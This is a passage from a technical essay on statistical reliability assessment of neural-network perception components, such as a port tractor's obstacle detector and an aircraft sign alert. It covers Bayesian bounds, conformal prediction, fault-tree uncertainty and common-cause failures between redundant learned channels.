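where m is the number of images per sign and ρ is the correlation between two of them. In the earlier example, in which the network missed 1 per cent of signs nine times out of ten, ρ was 0.07. The factor is then 1.77, and the 6,800 images become about 12,000, taken of 1,000 signs. This is much cheaper, but the team has to know ρ.

Separate signs may not be independent either, since an aircraft can pass twenty of them in the same fog on one morning. Zhao and colleagues report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive demands makes little difference when failures are absent or rare, but add that this needs further study. The belief is hard to accept for a fleet tested at only a few airports, because thousands of successes there do not show how the network handles signs elsewhere.

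### Adding up small regions

Direct testing treats the component as a black box and makes no use of the fact that a network usually gives similar answers to similar inputs. Dong and colleagues built a reliability assessment model that does. It divides all possible inputs into small cells and calculates

p = Σ Oᵢ × λᵢ, summed over all cells i,

where Oᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the network's failure probability inside that cell. Suppose that the tractor has only three cells: clear weather with 90 per cent of demands and a failure probability of 0.001, rain with 9 per cent and 0.02, and low sun with 1 per cent and 0.5. The sum is 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.005 = 0.0077, and low sun accounts for two thirds of it.

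The real cells are far smaller, and the analyst proceeds in four steps:

1. Choose cells so small that all inputs in one cell have the same correct answer. The analyst estimates the size from the smallest distance between two examples with different labels.
2. Estimate each Oᵢ from a sample of operational data. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bump of probability on every data point and adding the bumps up.
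3. Estimate each λᵢ by feeding the network random inputs from the cell and counting the wrong answers. If the cell contains a labelled example, its label is the correct answer. If it contains none, the analyst takes the answer that the network itself gives most often. If it contains examples with different labels, λᵢ is set to 1.
4. Multiply, add up, and combine the uncertainties of all the estimates into an upper bound.

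Dong and colleagues tried this on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which points in a square belong to two classes, much as in the problem that Braband and Schäbe posed. They added two synthetic data sets of the same kind:

| Data set | Cells | Error on the test set | Estimated failure probability | 97.5 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
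| Sparse synthetic data | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
| Dense synthetic data | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

In every row the error on the test set is higher than the upper bound, by a factor of 3.7 for the Siemens challenge and 9.6 for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the networks, whose answers rarely change near a known point, and consider their estimate more informative than a test error because it uses many more test cases. But if the test set represents the operational profile, as they assume for the data as a whole, its error rate is an unbiased estimate of p. The bounds are therefore too low, unless the test sets were small enough for chance to explain the difference.

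The empty cells are a likely cause. If a network is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, its own majority vote makes the wrong answer count as correct, so the cell contributes no failures. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong if the network does worse than guessing in some regions, and suggest paying people to label those regions. The discrepancy is also largest for the sparse data, which should have more empty cells.

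The upper bounds are also implausibly close to the estimates. The calculation treats errors in different cells as independent, so they nearly cancel out across 62,500 cells. An error that many cells share, such as a bad choice of bump width, would not cancel. Dong and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and say they assumed it largely to keep the mathematics tractable. The published figures also contain an error. The variance of 0.000004 given for the Siemens challenge fits the bound only if it is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

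For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can evaluate them all. Dong and colleagues first compress each image to a few numbers, 8 for their underwater vehicle, and estimate the operational profile in that smaller space. They then sample a limited number of small regions around known images and take a weighted average of the failure probabilities. This adds the assumption that uncertainty from sources other than the choice of regions is negligible.

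They applied the method to object detectors in a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle, and presented the results as curves that settle as the number of sampled regions grows. For the ground vehicle, training the network to resist small disturbances lowered its mean average precision, a common score for detectors, from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They warn that such a loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. For the underwater vehicle, they also drew a fault tree with misclassification as a basic event and loss of a safe distance to underwater equipment as the top event. They could not set a target for it because hardly anyone has collected data on how often human divers and remote operators fail at the same inspections.

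### Starting from a prior belief

An assessor often knows something about a component before the test begins, for example how its developers trained and checked it. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior distribution over p and updates it with the test results. A uniform prior makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. After n demands without a failure, the mean of p is then

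1/(n + 2).

For 15,000 demands, the mean probability of failure per demand is 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, and 95 per cent of the distribution lies below 2 × 10⁻⁴, which agrees with the upper limit from the test without a prior.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a uniform prior can be dangerously optimistic after tests with few or no failures, because it contains unjustified assumptions even though it seems neutral. They say the same of the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. With the Jeffreys prior, the mean after 15,000 demands is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, half of what the uniform prior gives for the same evidence.

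Zhao and colleagues propose conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example 90 per cent confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴, and then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits this statement. If the requirement is 2 × 10⁻⁴, that prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁴ and 10 per cent just above 2 × 10⁻⁴, where an unacceptable component is hardest to expose. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the component meets the requirement is at least

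0.9(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 2 × 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

Confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 7,500 demands. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence needs about 29,000, nearly twice as many as in the test without a prior. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the Bayesian figure is the probability that this component is good enough.

The result depends on where the 90 per cent comes from. Zhao and colleagues would derive it from work during development, such as formal proofs that a network's answer does not change near given inputs. For conventional software, some researchers start from the probability that a program is perfect. The equivalent for a network would be the probability that its only remaining error is the Bayes error, which no classifier can avoid. An assessor would probably struggle to justify a high value for this probability in a network that reads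 camera images. The published theorems also require independent demands, a fixed network and a constant operational profile.

### Conformal prediction and generalisation bounds

Conformal prediction does not require a prior. According to Pai, *Quantifying Lower Reliability Bounds of Deep Neural Networks* (Scheerer, Take and Klamroth, 2024) uses it to derive lower bounds on a network's reliability from data on a trained component rather than from a safety target.

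In the usual form of the method, the network scores each possible answer by how poorly it fits the input. The engineer calculates the score of the correct answer for each of n labelled examples that the network has not seen, then sets a threshold that only a small share of these scores exceed. The chosen error rate α determines that share. In use, the component returns every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the new input and the labelled examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the returned set omits the correct answer with probability at most α. This bound holds for any network and any distribution of inputs.

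For α = 2 × 10⁻⁴ the method needs only 4,999 examples, a third of the 15,000. But the guarantee holds only on average over the sets of examples that the engineer might have drawn. With 4,999 examples, the true probability of omitting the correct answer exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁴ for up to 37 per cent of those sets. Reducing this to 5 per cent takes about 15,000 examples again. The returned set may also contain both "obstacle" and "no obstacle". The tractor has to brake when it does, so a weak network would meet its limit for missed obstacles by raising frequent false alarms.

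Generalisation bounds limit the error on new inputs using only the training results and properties of the network or the training method. A simple bound counts the forms a network can take, which is 2^8,000,000 for a network with a million 8-bit weights. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once means dividing δ by this number. A tolerance of 0.012 then requires about 19 billion training examples. With 26,393 examples, the tolerance exceeds 10, which is useless for an error rate between 0 and 1. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, but the size of modern networks remains a problem.

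EASA commissioned a two-year project that tested such bounds on aviation tasks, including speech recognition for air traffic control, aircraft damage inspection and collision avoidance for drones. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP*, the project's 2024 final report, that the bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. They found that some measures based on the size of a network's weights are even negatively correlated with what they are meant to predict. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulation of different scenarios, conformal prediction and error analysis.

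EASA wants applicants to add a margin for the generalisation gap to a network's measured error. For a deep network, an applicant currently has to obtain this margin from tests on separate data. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about the project, states that the agency used the project's first findings in Issue 02 of its concept paper.

### A proposed certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes turning a statistical bound on failure probability into a legal certificate. A public authority would first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the component must tolerate. The developer would then show that the component stays within the limit, without giving anyone access to the network's internals. Setting the limit publicly before the test is sensible because it prevents developers from choosing a limit that their product happens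 to meet.

The technical part is less convincing. The developer creates many slightly disturbed copies of each test image and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a transformation, its tail gives the probability that a disturbance causes an error. The developer averages this probability over many images of one category and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

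Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking system. They divide a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, but give no measured failure rate. They observe that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for this limit in advance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ and 99 per cent confidence, the one-sided formula gives 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million images a second.

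Reading a probability of 10⁻⁹ from a normal curve does not solve the problem, because it lies six standard deviations from the mean, where no realistic sample can show whether the curve still fits. In the validation that Levy and Perl cite, the method came within 1 per cent of the exact values for small collision-avoidance networks. That is a good result for error rates of a few per cent, but it is no evidence of accuracy at 10⁻⁹.

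The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. A detector that misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in undisturbed images could therefore pass if its correct answers did not change when the images were disturbed. A fault tree must include both these misses and the errors that disturbances cause.

### How uncertainty passes through a tree

The analyst can pass the uncertainty in these numbers up the tree by simulation, whichever method supplied them. A program draws a value for each basic event from its distribution, calculates the top event's probability, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain that probability is.

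For a small tree, trying a few upper bounds may be enough. Suppose the 0.01 for the tractor's camera comes from 10 misses in 1,000 demands. The 95 per cent upper bound is 0.017, and entering it raises the top event only from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the power supply's failure rate comes from a single failure in 100,000 hours, its upper bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and entering that instead raises the top event to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴. More operating data on the power supply would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the result more than any further testing of the network.

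Entering an upper bound for every event is usually cautious, but the result is not guaranteed to have the same confidence level as the individual bounds. With ten separate bounds at 95 per cent, the guaranteed confidence that all ten hold is only 50 per cent. The combined result may still be cautious, because one event that exceeds its bound can be offset by others far below theirs. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence overall, the analyst needs a 99.5 per cent bound for each event.

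Means are simpler to handle, with one important exception. If two channels have separate uncertain failure probabilities, and the evidence about one has no bearing on the other, the mean of their product is the product of their means. If both channels use the same network, they share one unknown p. Even if the channels fail independently for any given p, the mean probability that both fail is

E(p²) = E(p)² + Var(p),

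where E stands for the mean and Var for the variance. After n demands without a failure and a uniform prior, this becomes

E(p²) = 2 / [(n + 2)(n + 3)] ≈ 2 × E(p)².

For n = 15,000, the mean probability of a double failure is 8.9 × 10⁻⁹, about twice the product of the means, 4.4 × 10⁻⁹. The two differ because if the test happened to underestimate the network's failure probability, it did so for both channels. With three channels, the factor rises from two to six. With a Jeffreys prior, the factor for two channels is three.

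The factor can be larger when the uncertainty is wide. If an assessor assigns a 90 per cent probability to p being 10⁻⁵ and 10 per cent to it being 10⁻³, the mean probability of a double failure is more than eight times the product of the means. A simulation must draw one value of p and use it for both channels. If it draws a separate value for each channel, the result will omit this factor without any warning. Inputs that make both channels fail at the same moment increase the risk further, and this calculation does not include them.

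### When a number expires

A bound on the failure probability applies to one version of the component and one operational profile. If the profile drifts, the operator has to reweight the figures for each cell, as with the detector that has separate figures for day and night.

Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously from in-service data, which needs no labels, and adding a detector for sudden changes. Their cells may also need revision, because new labelled examples can show that inputs with different correct answers lie closer together than assumed. Neither measure reveals a change inside a cell, such as a new type of reflective clothing that causes the network to make errors in clear weather.

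Retraining can change the network's answer to any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly. A higher average accuracy does not show that the old bound still holds, so the team has to restart its count of failure-free demands. It can replay earlier demands if the operator recorded them, but must leave out any it used for retraining. Moving the network to another processor also requires a new check, since Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational one.

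The bound does not apply outside the operating domain. Levy and Perl propose that their certificate lapse when the environment shifts materially, and they require a new one after a material update or a change of domain. For sudden departures from the domain, such as extreme weather, they rely on a runtime monitor that makes the vehicle fall back to a safe manoeuvre.

As long as the version and the profile remain the same, data from service can improve the estimate. The uniform prior and 15,000 demands without a failure lead to a beta distribution with parameters a = 1 and b = 15,001, whose mean is a/(a + b). Each failure in service adds 1 to a, and each success adds 1 to b. Suppose that the aircraft then encounter 10,000 more signs:

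| Missed signs in service | Mean failure probability | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

One missed sign leaves the upper bound just below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a second pushes it above.

The calculation works only if someone notices the failures. When the alert fails to sound but the pilots see the sign and stop, nothing prompts a report. If the airline learns of only half the missed signs, 15,000 signs without a reported miss support a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Comparing each aircraft's recorded position with a map of the airport's signs would find many of these unreported misses.

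According to Zhao and colleagues, if such data are not yet sufficient, the system may enter service under restrictions, with the operator bearing the remaining risk. The operator can then relax the restrictions as confidence grows. For example, a port could keep its tractors at walking pace until they have encountered enough obstacles without missing one. However, those encounters count as evidence only for walking pace, because at higher speeds the camera has to detect obstacles from further away.

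## Common-cause failures and dependence between channels

Two learned channels usually do not fail independently, but assuming that they do removes nearly all the testing needed to show that the pair has a small failure probability. Showing that one channel misses at most one obstacle in 1,000 takes about 3,000 demands without a miss. If two such channels failed independently, an AND gate would give the pair a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. Showing that directly would take about three million demands without a failure of the pair.

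The correct formula for two channels A and B is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

The product formula uses B's ordinary failure probability where it should use the probability that B fails given that A has failed. But an obstacle that A misses is probably harder to detect than average. It may be a person in dark clothing on a wet evening, whom B is also more likely to miss. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can only say that the pair fails no more often than its better channel. For the port tractor, whose camera misses 0.01 of obstacles and whose radar misses 0.001, the joint probability could be as high as 0.001 instead of 0.00001. The probability of the top event would then be 1.1 × 10⁻³, ten times the earlier result.

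### What two learned channels share

Dirt on a camera's lens affects every network that reads the camera, and so do mistakes in shared pre-processing. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system. A poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data caused the accident, and that software had no diverse backup.

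Fog can impair several cameras at once. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, expect that a vision system for aircraft in poor visibility will need several types of sensor, such as visible-light and infrared cameras, because no single type can see through snow, fog and heavy rain.

Other shared causes arise during development. If two teams train their networks on the same images, and none of the images show a person lying on the ground, both networks may miss people in that position. If both teams use labels that class seated people as cargo, both networks will miss anyone sitting on the ground. Two networks with the same architecture may also lose the same details, for example because both shrink the image until a distant person covers only a few pixels.

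Two channels can depend on the same pretrained network, which is easy to overlook. Developers often take a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images and adapt it to their own task. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, observe that people naturally pick the "best available" network for this, and warn that the approach may not suit safety-critical functions. Two teams working independently can therefore choose the same base network and inherit the same weaknesses. They add that putting several functions on one chip can complicate the search for common failures, although using different kinds of processor on that chip may help to reveal design errors.

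Models built by teams that shared none of this would still face the same obstacles, and some obstacles, such as a grey pallet on grey concrete in the rain, are hard for every model to detect.

Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, reviewed 83 studies published between 2011 and 2018 and found none that focused on defence against common-cause failure.

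### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to enter shared causes in a fault tree is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β (beta) of each channel's failures comes from causes that strike all channels at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two channels with failure probability p, the analyst needs three basic events:

- A, channel A fails for reasons of its own: (1 − β)p
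- B, channel B fails for reasons of its own: (1 − β)p
- K, a shared cause makes both fail: βp

Each channel has an OR gate, and K is an input to both gates, just like the tractor's power supply. The minimal cut sets are {K} and {A, B}, so

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

Suppose that two networks each miss 4 per cent of obstacles and that β is 0.1. The probability that both miss the same obstacle is 0.004 + 0.036² = 0.0053, more than three times the product of their individual probabilities, 0.0016. This ratio grows as the channels improve. If each network misses only 0.1 per cent, the joint probability is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the product. Adding the second channel reduces the failure probability by at most a factor of 1/β, here 10, however good the channels are.

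For hardware, engineers can estimate β with a scoring scheme in IEC 61508, which gives points for measures such as separate cable routes, different technologies and trained maintenance staff, and converts the score into a β of typically a few per cent. These values reflect the things that make physical parts fail together, such as heat, damp, vibration and careless maintenance. Putting two computers in separate cabinets makes it less likely that both overheat, but it doesn't reduce the chance that two networks trained on the same images make the same errors.

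A second copy of a trained network protects only against a breakdown of the computer. Two copies that receive the same image always give the same answer, so their β is 1. A second valve of the same model is more useful because the two valves wear out at different times.

The model is also weak for systems with three or more channels. It assumes that a shared cause makes every channel fail, but a difficult image may cause only two of three networks to fail.

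### Why separate development is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why channels fail together even when their developers have had no contact. The paper is about conventional programs, but its argument applies equally well to trained networks.

Imagine all the networks that separate teams might produce for the same task. Let θ(x) be the share of these networks that fail on input x. We can think of θ(x) as the difficulty of x. Suppose we pick two of the networks at random.

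1. On a given input x, each network fails with probability θ(x). Because the two were picked independently, both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Inputs arrive with the probabilities P(x) of the operational profile. On average, one network therefore fails with probability E(θ) = Σ P(x)θ(x), and both fail with probability E(θ²) = Σ P(x)θ(x)².
3. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

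P(both fail) = E(θ)² + Var(θ).

The product formula gives the squared mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and since it cannot be negative, the product is the best case. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the networks fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Hard signs likewise made failures dependent across the twelve successive images in the braking alert. Eckhardt and Lee's formula resembles the one for two channels that share an uncertain p, but there the variance shrinks as testing makes p better known, whereas here it remains even if the analyst knows every probability exactly.

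The effect can be large even if hard inputs are rare:

| Demands | Share of all demands | Difficulty | Contribution to one network failing | Contribution to both failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.006 | 0.0025 |

The product of the two failure probabilities is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the true joint probability is seventy times higher. The second network therefore makes missed obstacles only 2.4 times rarer, rather than the 167 times expected under independence.

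In this example, 42 per cent of each network's failures coincide with a failure of the other. This share, which an analyst might use as β, changes with the operational profile and with training. In a port where only 0.1 per cent of demands are hard, it falls to 17 per cent for the same networks. If further training eliminates every error on ordinary demands, each network's failure probability drops from 0.006 to 0.005, the joint probability stays at 0.0025, and the share rises to 50 per cent. A β measured at another site or on an earlier version can therefore be too high or too low.

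Eckhardt and Lee were mainly interested in systems that take a majority vote among an odd number of versions, and they found that adding versions does not always help. If the hard demands have a difficulty of 0.7, one network fails on 0.80 per cent of all demands, a vote among three on 0.78 per cent, and a vote among five on 0.84 per cent. When most networks are wrong about an input, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. The tractor avoids this problem because it brakes as soon as one channel detects an obstacle.

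The formula gives an average over all pairs that the teams might have produced, so a particular pair can be better or worse. It also contains an unknown function θ. For a particular pair, the analyst can run both channels on the same demands and count how often both fail. In the example above, 2,000 demands would produce about five joint failures, compared with 0.07 if the channels were independent, so strong dependence is easy to detect. Confirming independence is much harder, because a test with no joint failures would need about 84,000 demands to support the figure of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. Even then, it would not reveal mistakes that the test labels share with both networks. The freight-train study includes an independence test.

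### Channels that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's two networks come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider channels that developers build by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E(θ_A) × E(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

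The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easier for the other. If it is negative, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose a camera network and a radar network each have the difficulties in the table above, but their hard demands do not overlap. The camera often misses obstacles in low sun, and the radar often misses obstacles next to metal fences. When one channel faces a hard demand, the other misses it with a probability of 0.001. The probability that both miss is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than a third of the product of their separate miss probabilities and 228 times lower than for two networks with the same hard demands.

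Even a small overlap between the demands that are hard for each channel can reduce this advantage. If a tenth of the camera's hard demands are also hard for the radar, the joint probability rises to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, seven times the product. People partly hidden behind containers could easily account for such an overlap, since neither light nor radar waves pass through steel. For a diverse pair, looking for inputs that make both channels fail is therefore more useful than improving either channel's average performance.

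Differences in design help only if they change which inputs are difficult. Two networks with different architectures trained on the same images may still tend to miss the same obstacles, while a different sensor is much more likely to change which obstacles are hard to detect. Littlewood and Rushby note that the theory shows diversity is beneficial under plausible assumptions but does not help to quantify the benefit for a particular system.

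Testing can also make channels less diverse as it makes each one more reliable. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for software versions that improve through debugging. If both of the tractor's teams correct their networks with the same collection of difficult images, they remove the same weaknesses and leave the same ones behind. The joint failure probability may still fall, but it becomes a larger share of each network's failure probability, so a measurement of dependence made before the corrections no longer applies.

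### Experiments with programs and networks

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports the best-known test of independence, which dates from the 1980s. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

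Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure counts would imply about 127 inputs on which two or more failed. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

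The published counts imply that a single program failed on an average of 702 inputs in a million, while both programs in a pair failed on an average of 13, taken over all 351 possible pairs. Joint failures were therefore 54 times less frequent than failures of a single program, but 36 times more frequent than they would be if the programs failed independently.

Pairs of programs varied widely around this average. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one of the Californian programs failed on all of the same inputs, so combining the two would have been no better than using the Virginian program alone. Another Virginian program failed 53 times and shared only two of those failures with any Californian program. Knowing where the programmers had studied would not have been enough to tell the useful pairs from the useless ones.

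About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. This fault made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs, so a shared mistake can cause few shared failures. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the common faults. They cautioned that their result applied to one application and that the programs were short, at most 1,004 lines each.

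Cost long limited interest in N-version systems because each additional version needed its own programmers. Language models have changed this, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Programs generated by repeated requests to the same model fit Eckhardt and Lee's assumption of random draws from one population better than the students' programs did, and there is little reason to expect them to fail independently.

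*N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) applies the N-version idea to learned components. The Laboratory for System Dependability at the University of Tsukuba, where Machida works, lists several ways to make the versions differ, including different training data, algorithms, software libraries and parameters. In one of the group's experiments, three networks classified 2,520 images of traffic signs. A convolutional network made 130 errors, and networks labelled "Expand" and "Dense" made 157 and 247.

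| Networks | Images that all of them got wrong | Number expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and Expand | 96 | 8 |
| All three | 64 | 0.8 |

The Expand network also failed on 74 per cent of the images that the convolutional network got wrong. For this pair, a β of a few per cent from a hardware table would have been far too low.

The researchers counted an error as covered if at least one network gave the right answer. This measure suits a tractor that brakes whenever any channel detects something, but a system that has to name the sign also needs a way to choose between the networks when they disagree. Two or more of the three networks were wrong together on at least 96 images, so a majority vote could have been right on at most 96.2 per cent of the images, compared with 94.8 per cent for the convolutional network alone.

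The Dense network made the most errors overall but none on the 117 images of stop, no-entry and no-stopping signs, which the researchers considered particularly important. The other two networks both misread the same two stop signs. Adding the Dense network therefore removed every joint error on these signs, but a developer who chose networks by overall accuracy would have discarded it. Because the sample is small, the absence of joint errors shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the joint error rate on these signs is below 2.5 per cent.

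In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida (2024) try to increase diversity by combining a transformer, which works differently from a convolutional network, with models of other types. As with the cameras and radars, the benefit depends on whether the transformer tends to misclassify different images than the other models do.

According to Zhao and colleagues, there is still no rigorous general way to derive a limit for each channel from the limit a regulator sets for a two-channel system, because a hard demand is likely to make both channels fail.

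### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this difficulty by asking whether one of the channels is free of faults. They started from the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and an engineer might claim that its design has none.

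They call a channel perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. For the complex channel A, the assessor estimates the usual failure probability per demand, p_A. For the simple channel B, the assessor estimates p_B, the probability that it is not perfect. The argument has four steps:

1. Either channel can make the system safe, so the system fails only if both fail. If B is perfect, the system never fails.
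2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that it fails on every demand on which A fails.
3. The system then fails at most as often as A fails while B is imperfect.
4. Imperfection is a permanent property of B and does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand, and the probabilities can be multiplied:

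P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

This product remains valid even when some demands are hard. Hard demands can make two unreliable channels fail together, but they do not change whether B is perfect. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵.

This number is an average over designs, like the probability of a hidden development error. About 99 in 100 such systems would never fail because of a design fault, and the remaining one could fail on one demand in 1,000.

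The product also assumes that the assessor knows p_A and p_B. In practice there are only beliefs about them, and these may depend on each other. If channel A fails in a test, an assessor may begin to wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements, which would cast doubt on channel B as well. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with an extra probability C that something common to both channels is wrong, in which case they assume that the system always fails. The result is approximately

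P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's mean values for p_A and p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which is also the lowest probability of common-cause failure that British guidance recommends claiming for nuclear systems. With the other numbers as before, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ would shrink the product to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be just above 10⁻⁵. Beyond that point, the only way to lower the bound is to justify a smaller C.

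C has to cover problems like the one on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system used whichever it judged healthier. Both had known faults, and the one it chose could not send its commands to the pumps. An independent device also measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of what made a computer "healthy", which affected the requirements for both the fuel computers and the warning computer.

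The value of p_B is also hard to justify. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is strong evidence, but the specification may be wrong, so Littlewood and Rushby define perfection in terms of the critical safety properties rather than the detailed requirements. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for thoroughly analysed software, but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. If testing or analysis for the final assessment reveals even one fault in channel B, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers have to replace the whole channel.

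Alternatively, the assessor can provide only confidence limits. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Povyakalo, who derived this rule, summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule does not assume that the two beliefs are independent, but a 15 per cent doubt is large for a safety-critical system.

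In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which allows channel B a failure probability that is practically zero. This is easier to believe of a real device, but the assessor's beliefs about the two channels can still depend on each other.

For the tractor, the network would be channel A, and the difficulty is finding a suitable channel B. A second network does not qualify, because nobody can plausibly claim that a network that reads camera images will never miss an obstacle. That puts p_B close to 1, so the bound is barely better than p_A. A laser scanner that stops the tractor whenever something reflects its beam within ten metres has much simpler software. But Littlewood and Rushby apply the term "perfect" to a channel's whole design, including its sensor, so the scanner is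 not perfect either if it sometimes misses a person in a black coat.

The argument works better if a simple device can do the whole safety task. A port could fence off an area for the tractors and let people in only through gates that cut the tractors' power when they open. An engineer can examine everything about such an interlock except breakdowns, which the fault tree counts separately. Zhao and colleagues mention another arrangement, where a simpler classifier takes over when the main one has low confidence. Developers may be able to verify the simpler classifier formally, but it does not take over when the main classifier is confident and wrong.

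A second channel that can stop the tractor also adds false alarms. If two learned channels each cause one unnecessary stop in 100 hours, the tractor may stop needlessly as often as once in 50 hours. Littlewood and Rushby show that a possibly perfect channel adds much less to this rate, because it can cause false alarms only if it is imperfect, which is unlikely. If both channels are networks, the port may be tempted to make them less sensitive, and would then lose some of the protection it bought the second one to provide.

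## Markov models of a learned component with a monitor and a fallback

A designer can use a monitor and a fallback instead of a second channel that runs all the time. The monitor checks the learned component while it works, and the fallback takes over when the monitor signals a problem. For the port tractor, the fallback might be a remote driver in a control room. *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1990) analysed a similar arrangement, recovery blocks, which combine two versions of a program with an acceptance test.

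### Where a static tree falls short

An analyst can easily add the event "the network is wrong and the monitor raises no flag" to a static tree, but its probability is hard to find. Fog raises the miss probability for as long as it lasts, so misses come in clusters. The monitor may have stopped working weeks ago without anyone noticing. The remote driver takes over, drives for a while and hands back. The risk at any moment depends on which of these conditions the system is in and how long it tends to stay there, and a static tree cannot represent time.

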